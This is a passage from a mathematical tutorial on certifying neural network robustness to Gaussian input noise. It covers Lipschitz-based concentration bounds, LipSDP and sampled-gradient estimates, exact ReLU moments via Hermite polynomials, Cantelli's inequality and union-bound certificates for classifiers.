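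To get a tail bound, let M be the median of f and take the set where f ≤ M. Its probability is at least 1/2, which is Φ(0). At any point within distance r of this set, f is at most M + Lr. So

P(f > M + t) ≤ 1 − Φ(t/L).

The right side is the exact tail of a normal variable with standard deviation L, so no function with Lipschitz constant L can have a heavier tail above its median than a linear function with the same constant.

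For a failure probability of 0.001, the bound around the median gives t = 3.09L, while the exponential bound around the mean gives t = 3.72L. Integrating the tail shows that the mean and the median differ by at most L/√(2π), or about 0.4L, so a deviation of 3.49L from the mean is also enough. The exponential form is more common because it is easier to combine with other bounds.

### Other covariance matrices

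For a general Gaussian input x = μ + Az, we can treat the output as a function of the standard vector z. Moving z by some distance moves x by at most ‖A‖ times as much, so

P(f(x) − E[f(x)] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²‖A‖²)),

where ‖A‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If the noise is independent with standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate, the effective Lipschitz constant is 0.1L.

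Correlated noise can make the band much wider. Suppose the noise on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has standard deviation 1 in each pixel and correlation 0.1 between every two pixels. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is then 1 + 783 × 0.1 = 79.3, so the band is 8.9 times as wide as for independent noise. The extra width is necessary only for a network that responds to overall brightness. It is therefore better to multiply the first weight matrix by A and bound the slope of the combined function than to bound L and ‖A‖ separately.

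### One hidden layer, with dependent units

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from the fact that L is the largest length the gradient can have. For the network with one hidden layer,

∇f(x) = Σ aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) wᵢ = WᵀDa,

where W has the weight vectors wᵢ as its rows and D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the activation function. ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so D can't lengthen a vector, and

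L ≤ |a|·‖W‖.

The biases don't affect this bound. For example, a single ReLU unit has Lipschitz constant |w| for any bias, so its variance proxy is at most |w|².

In the three example networks, |a| is 1. The squared norm ‖W‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products wᵢ·wⱼ. It is 1 in case A, 100 in case B and 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.9 in case C. The bound on L is exact in all three cases, because some inputs switch on every unit at once, and the gradient at those inputs has length |Σ aᵢwᵢ| = |a|·‖W‖.

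| Case | L | Bound at t = 4 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (orthogonal) | 1 | 0.0003 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| B (identical) | 10 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| C (inner products of 0.1) | 3.3 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The bound matches the one for independent features in case A and the one that allows any dependence in case B, and it also holds in case C. The theorem needs no assumption about the units because it applies to the whole network as one function of z, and only the coordinates of z have to be independent. Overlap between the weight vectors increases ‖W‖, which weakens the bound.

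For ReLU units, the exact L always gives a bound at least as tight as the one that holds under any dependence between units, because |WᵀDa| is at most Σ |aᵢ||wᵢ|. For tanh units, the exact L can give a looser bound. For example, tanh(10g) has L = 10, so its variance proxy is 100, whereas Hoeffding's lemma gives a proxy of 1.

The bounds in the table are far from the true probabilities, but they have the right general shape. Valettas proves in *On the Tightness of Gaussian Concentration for Convex Functions* (2017) that if f is convex and its variance is at least a fixed fraction of L², its two-sided tail is at least c·exp(−Ct²/L²), where c and C depend only on that fraction. ReLU networks with positive output weights are convex, and in our three cases the variance is 34%, 34% and 27% of L². When the variance is a tiny fraction of L², as it is for the largest of many |xᵢ|, bounds that use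 the variance can be much tighter.

The usual way to compute ‖W‖ is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW until its direction settles. The estimate approaches ‖W‖ from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly too small for a certificate. To be safe, one can round the estimate up to some s and check that s²I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, which ensures that ‖W‖ ≤ s.

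### Growth with depth

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a deep network is a product of its weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between each adjacent pair. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the weight matrices' norms.

Four layers of norm 3 give L ≤ 81. At a failure probability of 0.001, the certified band extends 301 above the mean, or 316 on each side if the 0.001 has to cover both tails. A band this wide gives no useful guarantee for a classifier whose margins are around 10. A norm of 3 isn't unusual. ReLU networks are commonly initialized with independent normal weights of variance 2/N, where N is the number of columns in the weight matrix, and a large square matrix of this kind has a norm of about 2.8.

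Scaman and Virmaux measured how much of this growth occurs in the network's actual Lipschitz constant. They trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on 15,000 points from a random smooth function of two variables. Because these networks have only two inputs, a grid search can closely estimate the largest gradient.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
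| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product for ten layers is more than 1,000 times the value from the grid search. Because the exponent has L² in its denominator, using the product makes the exponent more than a million times too small.

The product of the layers' norms is exact only if the direction each layer amplifies most lines up with the one the next layer amplifies most. Activation functions can switch coordinates off but can't rotate a vector freely, so in practice the directions don't match. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if the directions are random and each matrix strongly amplifies only one, every activation layer reduces the true constant by a factor of about π. Five layers have four activation layers between them, which gives a factor of π⁴, or nearly 100. Their SeqLip method removes part of this gap by maximising over the activation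 slopes between each pair of neighbouring layers, but the bound is still too loose for large networks. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product of norms is 3.62 × 10⁷, and an approximate version of SeqLip lowers it only to 5.45 × 10⁶.

Existing theory doesn't determine how fast L grows with depth, even for untrained networks. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues study ReLU networks with random normal weights in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (2023). With one hidden layer, L is very likely to be within a constant factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. So L often depends on the dimension, even though the dimension doesn't appear in the concentration inequality. With k hidden layers, their upper bound contains a factor of (3√2)ᵏ, which is almost two million for k = 10, but their lower bound of √d/4 doesn't grow with k.

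### Why the exact constant is hard to find

Consider one hidden layer of ReLU units with linearly independent weight vectors. Every on/off pattern then occurs for some input, and

L² = max Σᵢⱼ σᵢσⱼ aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), where each σᵢ is 0 or 1.

If none of the products aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) is negative, the maximum is reached with every unit on. If the signs are mixed, switching on a unit can increase some terms and decrease others, and there are 2ᵐ patterns to consider. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L is NP-hard by showing that a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, can be written in this form. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can find L for every such network unless P = NP.

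*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this result from Euclidean distance to all p-norms. It also describes a stronger result, that approximating L to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method is therefore extremely loose on some networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods based on integer programming and on branch and bound, but they take exponential time.

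### Semidefinite programs

The best-known compromise is LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Take two inputs that differ by a vector Δ. Let uᵢ = wᵢ·Δ be the difference between unit i's pre-activations and vᵢ the difference between its features. The activation function's slope lies between 0 and 1, so vᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, and vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0. Now suppose we can find numbers cᵢ ≥ 0 for which

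L²|Δ|² − (Σ aᵢvᵢ)² − 2 Σ cᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0

for every Δ and every vector v, including those that no pair of inputs produces. For the vectors that do occur, the last sum is at least zero, so the output changes by at most L|Δ|. The left side is a quadratic form in Δ and v. Finding the smallest L for which its matrix has no negative eigenvalues is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

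This helps, for example, if half of the output weights in case B are made negative. The output is then always zero, so the true L is 0, but the product of norms is still 10. Setting every cᵢ to 0.5 turns the expression above into a sum of squares at L = 5, so LipSDP halves the bound. It can't do better because it uses only the weights, and the same weights can give a slope of 5 with different biases. If the units with negative output weights had a bias of −1, some inputs would switch on only the positive ones, and the slope there would be 5.

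On networks trained for MNIST, the LipSDP bounds were almost equal to the true constant. LipSDP is hard to apply to large networks because its matrix needs a row for every input coordinate and every hidden unit, so a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units needs more than 10,000 rows. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several ways of splitting up or reformulating the program, but concludes that LipSDP methods generally still scale much worse than the product of norms.

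The gap has since narrowed. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, replace the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows in proportion to the depth. Their fastest version uses a formula at each layer instead of optimisation. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over the older semidefinite methods, and their bounds are still proven upper limits. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the earlier ECLipsE method gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and another successor, EP-LipSDP, keeps LipSDP's optimal bound by rewriting the program as an eigenvalue problem.

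### Estimates from sampled gradients

It is much easier to compute the gradient at many inputs and take the largest length found. Couellan's 2021 work on probabilistic robustness, for example, combines Chernoff's method with estimates of the network's local variation at its training points. The resulting tail probabilities may be realistic, but they are estimates. The gradient may be larger between the sampled points, so a sampled maximum is only a lower bound on L, and the concentration inequality needs an upper bound.

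In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the largest gradient at the data points had length 10.0, while the grid search found 17.1. Using 10.0 for L, we might report a failure probability of at most one in a million, but with 17.1 the same deviation guarantees only that it is at most about one in 120.

The error can be far larger when the steep region is rare. Let z be a standard normal variable and f = z + 100·max(0, z − 4). The slope is 1 except when z is above 4, which happens about three times in 100,000. Ten thousand random samples will miss that region 73% of the time, and we would then take L to be 1. The inequality would then imply that f exceeds its mean by 8 with probability at most 10⁻¹³, but the true probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

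Fitting a distribution to the samples doesn't remove the problem. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes CLEVER, which samples gradient lengths and uses extreme value theory to estimate their maximum. Goodfellow objected that the result is a statistical approximation and doesn't prove a bound.

### Functions that are Lipschitz only on a ball

Networks with squared or gated units have no finite Lipschitz constant, because their slopes grow without limit as the input moves outwards. But on a ball of radius R around the origin, the slope has a maximum, L_R, which we can use by changing the function outside the ball.

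Define f_R(x) as f(x) when |x| ≤ R, and otherwise as the value of f at the nearest point of the ball. Moving two points to the nearest points of a ball never increases the distance between them, so f_R has Lipschitz constant at most L_R everywhere, and the concentration inequality applies to it. The functions f and f_R differ only outside the ball, so

P(f ≥ E[f_R] + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L_R²)) + P(|x| > R).

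The last term is the price of the cut-off. The same inequality bounds it, because the length |x| is itself a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Its mean is at most √d, so

P(|x| ≥ √d + r) ≤ exp(−r²/2).

A larger ball makes this probability smaller but L_R larger.

The bound is centred on the mean of f_R, which may differ from the mean of f. If |f| never exceeds B, the two means differ by at most 2B·P(|x| > R). *Approximation power of random neural networks* (Bailey, Ji and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of error term when smoothing a function by averaging it over Gaussian shifts. If f is unbounded, we have to bound the average of |f − f_R| outside the ball directly.

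For example, in case A with squared units and exactly 100 inputs, f(x) = 0.1|x|², and its gradient has length 0.2|x|. With r = 4, the radius is 14, L_R is 2.8, and the input leaves the ball with probability at most exp(−8), or 0.0003. Allowing the same probability for the other term gives t = 4 × 2.8 = 11.2. Cutting off this function can only lower its mean, so the bound also holds around the mean of f. The output therefore exceeds its mean by 11.2 or more with probability at most 0.0007. The explicit bound for quadratic forms gives the same guarantee at t = 7.1, so the cut-off makes the band more than 50% wider. However, the cut-off method also works for deeper networks, whose outputs are not quadratic.

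The cut-off can also help with ReLU networks, since L may be much smaller near a given input than over the whole space. Xu and Sivaranjani's method computes a proved Lipschitz constant for a ball around a chosen input. It works forwards through the layers and finds a range for each pre-activation, which is the value at the centre plus or minus the ball's radius times a Lipschitz constant for that unit. If a ReLU unit's range doesn't include zero, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1 across the ball, which tightens the bounds for later layers. On small enough balls, the computed constant approaches the length of the gradient at the centre.

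However, Gaussian noise may not stay within such a small ball. Noise with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates has a typical length of about s√d. For 784 pixels and s = 0.1, a radius of 0.1 × (28 + 4) = 3.2 keeps the probability of leaving the ball below 0.0003. Reducing that probability to 10⁻⁹ increases the radius only to 3.4, so most of the radius comes from the number of pixels.

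## Using the exact mean and variance

The Lipschitz bound limits how far the output strays from its mean, but it doesn't give the mean, so we can't say where the band lies. It also allows for as much variation as the network's steepest slope permits, even if most inputs lie where the slope is gentler. For a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian input, we can calculate both the mean and the variance exactly. In case C the variance is 2.9, while L² is 10.9.

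### The mean of a ReLU feature

Write p(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) for the standard normal density. A ReLU unit with weight vector w and bias b has pre-activation b + |w|z, where z is a standard normal variable, and the unit is on when z > −b/|w|. Integrating (b + |w|z)p(z) over that range gives

E[max(0, b + |w|z)] = bΦ(b/|w|) + |w|p(b/|w|).

The first term is the bias times the probability that the unit is on. The second follows because zp(z) is the derivative of −p(z). Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, trace the formula's first use in neural networks to Frey and Hinton in 1999. For a weight vector of length 1, the mean is 0.399 with no bias, 1.083 with a bias of 1, and 0.083 with a bias of −1. Multiplying each unit's mean by its output weight and adding the results gives the network's mean output with no sampling error.

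A tanh unit with a nonzero bias has no such formula, but its mean is still a one-dimensional integral. Wu and colleagues approximate integrals like this with a weighted sum of the function's values at 100 fixed points. A certificate that used this method would also need a proven bound on the approximation error.

### Hermite polynomials and the covariance of two features

Writing Xᵢ for the feature of unit i, the variance of the output is

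Var(f) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

We therefore need the covariance of every pair of features. Each covariance is an integral over two correlated normal variables, which we can reduce to integrals over one variable using Hermite polynomials.

The normalised Hermite polynomials begin h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6. There is one of each degree, and for a standard normal z the mean of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any activation function for which E[φ(z)²] is finite has an expansion

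φ(z) = Σ cₖhₖ(z), with cₖ = E[φ(z)hₖ(z)].

The coefficient c₀ is the mean of the feature, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to its variance.

Now let U and V be standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Then

E[hⱼ(U)hₖ(V)] = ρᵏ if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

To prove this, we use the generating function exp(sz − s²/2) = Σ sᵏhₖ(z)/√k!. The variable sU + tV is normal with variance s² + t² + 2stρ, so the mean of exp(sU − s²/2)·exp(tV − t²/2) is exp(stρ). Expanding both sides in powers of s and t and comparing coefficients gives the result.

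If we expand both features and multiply, all the cross terms vanish, which leaves

Cov(φ(U), φ(V)) = Σ cₖ²ρᵏ, with k running from 1 upwards.

The higher terms therefore shrink very quickly when the correlation ρ is small. For ReLU, c₁² = 1/4, c₂² = 1/(4π), c₃ = 0 and c₄² = 1/(48π). At ρ = 0.1 the covariance is 0.0258, of which the first term contributes 0.025. Each feature has variance 0.341, so two pre-activations with a correlation of 0.1 produce features with a correlation of about 0.076.

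With biases, each unit has its own coefficients, so the product of the two units' degree-k coefficients replaces cₖ². Wright and colleagues' general theorem expresses these coefficients through derivatives of the unit's mean with respect to its bias. For ReLU, the first derivative is Φ(b/|w|), the probability that the unit is on. The leading term of the covariance is therefore wᵢ·wⱼ times the product of the two units' probabilities of being on.

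Wright and colleagues cut the series off after a fixed number of terms, which takes computation proportional to that number times m². For a certificate, we also need a bound on what the omitted terms contribute. If we stop after degree K, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the remainder by |ρ|ᴷ⁺¹ times the geometric mean of the two units' leftover variances (each unit's variance minus the squares of the coefficients already used). We can compute the leftover variances exactly because the variance of a single ReLU feature has a closed form, even with a bias. For ρ = 0.1, no biases and K = 1, the bound is 0.0009 and the true remainder is 0.0008.

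### The closed form for ReLU units without biases

When neither unit has a bias, we can sum the series. The derivative of E[φ(U)φ(V)] with respect to ρ is E[φ′(U)φ′(V)], as we can check by comparing the two series. For ReLU, φ′ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so this derivative is the probability that both units are on.

That probability depends only on the angle θ between the two weight vectors, where cos θ = ρ. In the plane containing them, the direction of a Gaussian input is uniformly distributed, and the directions that switch on both units span an angle of π − θ out of 2π. The probability is therefore (π − arccos ρ)/(2π). Integrating from ρ = 0, where the two features are independent and the mean of their product is 1/(2π), gives

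E[max(0, U)max(0, V)] = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/(2π).

For weight vectors of other lengths, we multiply by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. *An Application of the Holonomic Gradient Method to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) gives both formulas for arbitrary variances, and *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016) derives them from the Hermite coefficients. To get the covariance, we subtract the product of the means, which is 1/(2π) for weight vectors of length 1. At ρ = 1 the covariance equals the variance, 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. At ρ = −1 it is only −0.159, because two opposite units are never both active.

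Twice this expression is the arc-cosine kernel of degree 1. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, use it to measure the similarity of two fixed inputs after they pass through an infinitely wide network with random Gaussian weights. The pre-activation w·x is symmetric in w and x, so the formula also applies to two fixed weight vectors and a random input.

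### The variance of the example networks

In case A the features are uncorrelated, and the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.341 = 0.34. In case C the 100 individual variances again contribute 0.34, and the 9,900 ordered pairs of different units contribute 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.0258 = 2.55. The variance is therefore 2.89, and the standard deviation is 1.70.

The formula also accounts for the signs of the output weights. If half of the output weights in case B are negative, the positive and negative terms cancel and the variance is zero, whereas LipSDP could only halve the bound on L for that network.

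### Cantelli's inequality

The simplest tail bound that uses the variance σ² is Cantelli's inequality:

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²) for every t > 0.

Cantelli's inequality follows from Markov's inequality. Let X = f − E[f], with variance σ², and let t > 0 and s ≥ 0. If X ≥ t, then (X + s)² ≥ (t + s)². The mean of (X + s)² is σ² + s², so P(X ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + s²)/(t + s)². The right side is smallest when s = σ²/t, which gives the bound σ²/(σ² + t²). The same bound holds for the lower tail. For both tails together, Chebyshev's inequality gives σ²/t².

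In case C, the two bounds compare as follows.

| t | True probability | Lipschitz bound | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.007 |

At t = 4 Cantelli's bound is less than a third of the Lipschitz bound, because σ² is only 27% of L². At t = 10 the Lipschitz bound is smaller, because its faster decay outweighs its larger constant, L². The Lipschitz bound falls like exp(−t²/(2L²)). Cantelli's bound falls roughly like 1/t² when t is large, so doubling t only divides the bound by about four. The two bounds cross at t ≈ 8.4, where both are about 0.04.

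Cantelli's inequality is the best possible bound given only the mean and variance, because some distributions attain it. For σ² = 2.89 and t = 10, one such distribution puts 2.8% of its probability at 10 above the mean and the rest at 0.29 below it. Cantelli's inequality must cover this distribution, but a network with L = 3.3 and a Gaussian input can't produce it, because the network's output can't jump from one value to another.

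For small failure probabilities, Cantelli's bound is much looser than the Lipschitz bound. In case C with δ = 0.001, the band extends 12.3 above the mean under the Lipschitz bound and 53.8 under Cantelli's. With δ = 10⁻⁶, it extends 17.4 and about 1,700 respectively. Cantelli's bound is therefore useful when δ is a few per cent or more.

Since both bounds always hold, we can use whichever is smaller at a given t. Paouris and Valettas (2017), in *A Gaussian small deviation inequality for convex functions*, call this kind of combination naive, but add that it seems to be of the right order for at least one family of norms.

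### The Gaussian Poincaré inequality

The variance and the Lipschitz constant are connected by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which states that for a standard Gaussian input

Var(f) ≤ E[|∇f|²].

The right side is at most L², so the variance never exceeds L².

Hermite polynomials give a short proof. In one dimension, the derivative of hₖ is √k·hₖ₋₁, so if f = Σ cₖhₖ, the mean of f′² is Σ kcₖ². The variance of f is Σ cₖ² over k ≥ 1, and each of its terms is at most the matching term of the first sum. The same argument works in several dimensions with products of Hermite polynomials, one for each coordinate, where k is the total degree. Equality holds only for linear functions.

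For one hidden layer of ReLU units, E[|∇f|²] is the sum of aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) times the probability that units i and j are both on. Using the formula for that probability, we get the following values.

| Case | Variance | E[\|∇f\|²] | L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (orthogonal) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B (identical) | 34.1 | 50 | 100 |
| C (inner products of 0.1) | 2.89 | 3.13 | 10.9 |

In case C, nearly all of the gap between the variance and L² arises because the gradient is usually much shorter than its maximum. It reaches that maximum when all 100 units are on, but about half of them are off on a typical input. Using the Poincaré bound of 3.13 instead of the exact variance in Cantelli's inequality would raise the tail bound at t = 4 only from 0.153 to 0.164. The Poincaré bound is therefore a good substitute for the exact variance when the covariances are hard to calculate but the average squared gradient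 is not.

### When the variance can replace L² in the exponent

The bound exp(−t²/(2σ²)), which would combine the smaller constant with the faster decay, holds for linear functions but not in general. The earlier function f = z + 100·max(0, z − 4) is a counterexample. Its steep region contains only about three inputs in 100,000, too few to affect the variance much, but it determines the tail. The variance is 1.04, so the bound would put the probability of exceeding the mean by 8 at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the true probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

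Nguyen (2019), in *An improved bound for the Gaussian concentration inequality*, gives conditions under which the replacement is valid for the upper tail. The function must have two derivatives that don't grow too fast, and E[exp(λ|f|)] must be finite for every λ ≥ 0, which is automatic for a Lipschitz function. The restrictive condition is that

∂ᵢf(x)·∂ⱼf(y)·∂ᵢⱼf(z) ≤ 0

for all points x, y and z and all coordinates i and j. This holds, for example, if f increases in every coordinate and none of its second derivatives is ever positive. In one dimension the condition requires a monotonic, concave function, so the slope can't suddenly increase as it does in the example above.

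The proof bounds H(λ), the moment generating function of the deviation f − E[f], through its derivative, as Herbst's argument does. Integrating by parts shows that H′(λ) equals λσ²H(λ) plus a remainder, which the condition on the signs keeps from being positive. Hence H(λ) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for λ ≥ 0, and Chernoff's method turns this into a bound on the upper tail of f.

The output f in the three example networks is convex, so its upper tail doesn't meet Nguyen's condition, but its lower tail does. In each case we can rotate the input to make every first-layer weight zero or positive, and the rotation doesn't change the distribution of the output. If we also smooth the ReLUs slightly, −f decreases in every coordinate and has no positive second derivatives, so it satisfies the condition. In case C, the probability that the output falls 3 or more below its mean is then at most exp(−9/5.79), or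 0.21. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 0.24 and the Lipschitz bound is 0.66, while the true probability is about 0.01.

Paouris and Valettas prove a lower-tail bound for every convex function with finite variance, whatever the signs of its first-layer weights. If M is the median,

P(f < M − t) ≤ ½ exp(−(π/1024)·t²/σ²).

The function doesn't have to be Lipschitz, so the bound also covers squared units with positive output weights. For a concave function, the same bound holds for the upper tail.

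The proof uses Ehrhard's inequality, which implies that if f is convex and F(s) is the probability that f ≤ s, then Φ⁻¹(F(s)) is a concave function of s. If f were normally distributed, this function would be a straight line. A concave curve lies below its tangent, so the tangent at the median limits the probability that f falls far below the median. A steeper tangent means a thinner lower tail. The slope is proportional to the density of f just above the median, which can't be very small if the variance is small.

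The constant π/1024 is about 0.003, compared with 0.5 in a normal tail. The inequality is therefore tighter than the Lipschitz bound around the median only when the variance is less than L²/163. In case C the variance is L²/3.8, so the Lipschitz bound is much tighter. The constant is small mostly because Paouris and Valettas use a simple estimate of the density near the median, obtained from Markov's inequality.

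For classifiers, the bigger obstacle is the sign of the output weights. We need to bound the lower tail of the margin, but a margin usually has output weights of both signs, so it is generally neither convex nor concave. Unless a network satisfies one of these sets of conditions, we can use only Cantelli's inequality and the Lipschitz bound.

### Superconcentration

The variance can also be far below L² even when the gradient has its maximum length everywhere. The standard example is the largest of n independent standard normal variables. At almost every point, the output changes by the same amount as the largest coordinate and is unaffected by small changes in the others. The gradient therefore has length 1, so L² and E[|∇f|²] are both 1. But the variance is only about 0.18 for n = 100 and tends to zero as n grows.

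The maximum varies little because other coordinates are close to the largest. If we lower the largest coordinate by one unit, the output falls only until the second largest becomes the maximum. The gradient doesn't capture this effect because it describes only very small movements. The normal density falls steeply near the expected maximum, which is roughly √(2 ln n), so the gap between the leading coordinates is only of order 1/√(ln n). The maximum varies by a similar amount, so its variance is of order 1/ln n.

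Valettas uses Chatterjee's term "superconcentrated" for functions whose variance is at most a small fraction of E[|∇f|²]. As the proof of the Poincaré inequality shows, a Hermite component of degree k contributes k times as much to E[|∇f|²] as to the variance, so much of a superconcentrated function's variance must be in components of high degree. None of the three example networks is superconcentrated, since their variances are at least 68% of E[|∇f|²].

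The variance alone doesn't describe the tails of the maximum, because the upper and lower tails are very different. For n = 100, the mean is 2.51. The maximum exceeds the mean by at least 1.5 with probability 0.003, since one coordinate above 4.01 is enough. It falls at least 1.5 below the mean with probability 4 × 10⁻⁸, since all 100 coordinates must be below 1.01. The Lipschitz bound on both probabilities is 0.32.

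Paouris, Tikhomirov and Valettas (2019), in *Hypercontractivity, and Lower Deviation Estimates in Normed Spaces*, describe the same asymmetry for the largest of n absolute values. This maximum exceeds its mean by a fraction ε with probability roughly n^(−cε), but falls short by the same fraction with probability roughly exp(−n^(cε)), where c stands for constants that don't depend on n. They also prove that many other norms have very small lower tails. To do this, they smooth the norm by averaging it over Gaussian shifts, which keeps it convex and reduces its variance, and then apply the variance-sensitive bound to the result.

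### Why a normal approximation is not a certificate

If we treat the output as normal and compute the tail from Φ using the exact mean and variance, the result can be far below the true probability. This can happen even for a wide layer, where the central limit theorem seems to justify the approximation.

| Case | t | Standard deviations | Normal approximation | True probability | Best proved bound above |
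|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6.85 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003 (Lipschitz) |
| B | 40 | 6.85 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003 (Lipschitz) |
| C | 4 | 2.35 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.15 (Cantelli) |
| C | 10 | 5.88 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.010 (Lipschitz) |

Case A is the most favourable to the central limit theorem, with 100 independent terms of equal size, but even there the normal approximation underestimates the probability by a factor of nearly 300. In case B, where all the units are identical, a deviation of 40 is the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in case A, so the approximation gives the same answer, but the true probability is about 5,000 times larger.

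The far tail is heavier than in the approximation because it comes from unusual inputs. The variance is an average over all inputs, and on a typical input about half of the units are off. When the output is very large, nearly all of them are on, so the network is almost linear with slope L. In case C, the far tail therefore resembles that of a normal variable with variance 10.9, although the output's variance is 2.9.

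The Berry–Esseen theorem doesn't fix this, because its error bound is additive. For 100 units, the smallest error bound it can give is 0.05. If the normal approximation gives 10⁻⁶, we have therefore proved only that the true probability is at most 0.050001. Reducing the error bound to 10⁻⁶ would take at least 2 × 10¹¹ units, all of them independent.

Some theorems do control the relative error. Cramér proved in 1938 that for independent, identically distributed terms with a finite moment generating function near zero, the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail tends to 1 if the number of standard deviations grows more slowly than m^(1/6). For 100 units, m^(1/6) is about 2.2, which is below the 6.85 standard deviations in case A. The result also describes a limit, so it doesn't give a failure probability for any particular network.

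Adding more information about the distribution improves the estimate but doesn't make it a bound. The standard first correction uses the skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. In case A it raises the estimate from 4 × 10⁻¹² to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still almost 30 times too small. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated the probability that a unit's pre-activation exceeds 3 in random ReLU networks of width 256. For events too rare to appear in their samples, a normal approximation was less accurate than a method that also used the third cumulant, an unnormalised measure of skewness. Most of the normal approximation's error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, and replacing the sampled mean and variance with calculated ones made little difference.

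## Turning a tail bound into a guarantee about a classifier

The bounds so far give a failure probability for a chosen deviation t. A certificate starts from the other end. We choose an acceptable failure probability δ and need the deviation that goes with it. For the Lipschitz bound, setting exp(−t²/(2L²)) equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = L√(2 ln(1/δ)).

For δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and t is 5.26L, so the output falls 5.26L or more below its mean with probability at most one in a million. For δ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, t increases only to 6.44L, because it grows with the square root of ln(1/δ).

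### From the band to the decision

With two classes, the decision can change only if the margin falls to zero or below. If the mean margin is at least t, that requires a drop of at least t below the mean, which has probability at most δ. The condition to check is therefore

mean margin ≥ L√(2 ln(1/δ)),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two scores gives a valid value for L, but it is usually better to subtract the two classes' output weights first and bound the resulting function.

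A digit classifier receives a 784-pixel image plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each pixel. If its margin has Lipschitz constant L = 81, as in the earlier example of four layers of norm 3, multiplying by the noise standard deviation gives an effective Lipschitz constant of 0.81. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the mean margin must then be at least 5.26 × 0.81 = 4.26, which many classifiers could meet. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 per pixel would raise the requirement to 42.6, which few could meet.

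### The error in the mean

We can calculate the mean margin exactly for one hidden layer of ReLU units, but generally not for deeper networks, where we need a lower limit instead. The noise moves the input by at most 0.01 × √784 = 0.28 on average, which changes the margin by at most 81 × 0.28 = 22.7 on average. The mean margin is therefore at least the clean image's margin minus 22.7. But with this limit, the guarantee requires a clean margin of at least 27.

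Estimating the mean margin by sampling works much better. The average margin of N independent noisy copies has variance proxy L²/N, so it exceeds the true mean by L√(2 ln(1/β)/N) or more with probability at most β. With N = 10,000, β = 10⁻⁶ and L = 0.81, this error is only 0.04, so a sampled average of 4.30 is enough for the guarantee.

The failure rate is now guaranteed to be at most δ unless the sample was misleading, which had probability at most β. The tail bound therefore no longer avoids the risk of a misleading sample, which plain testing also has, but it still gives a much stronger guarantee. At the same confidence, plain testing with 10,000 runs and no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.0014, while the tail bound uses the same runs to guarantee a rate of at most one in a million.

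### Dividing δ among the rivals

With K classes, the predicted class has a margin over each of the K − 1 others, and the decision changes if any of these margins reaches zero. By the union bound, the total failure probability is at most δ if each margin fails with probability at most δ/(K − 1). The band for each margin becomes L√(2 ln((K − 1)/δ)), where L is now the Lipschitz constant of that margin.

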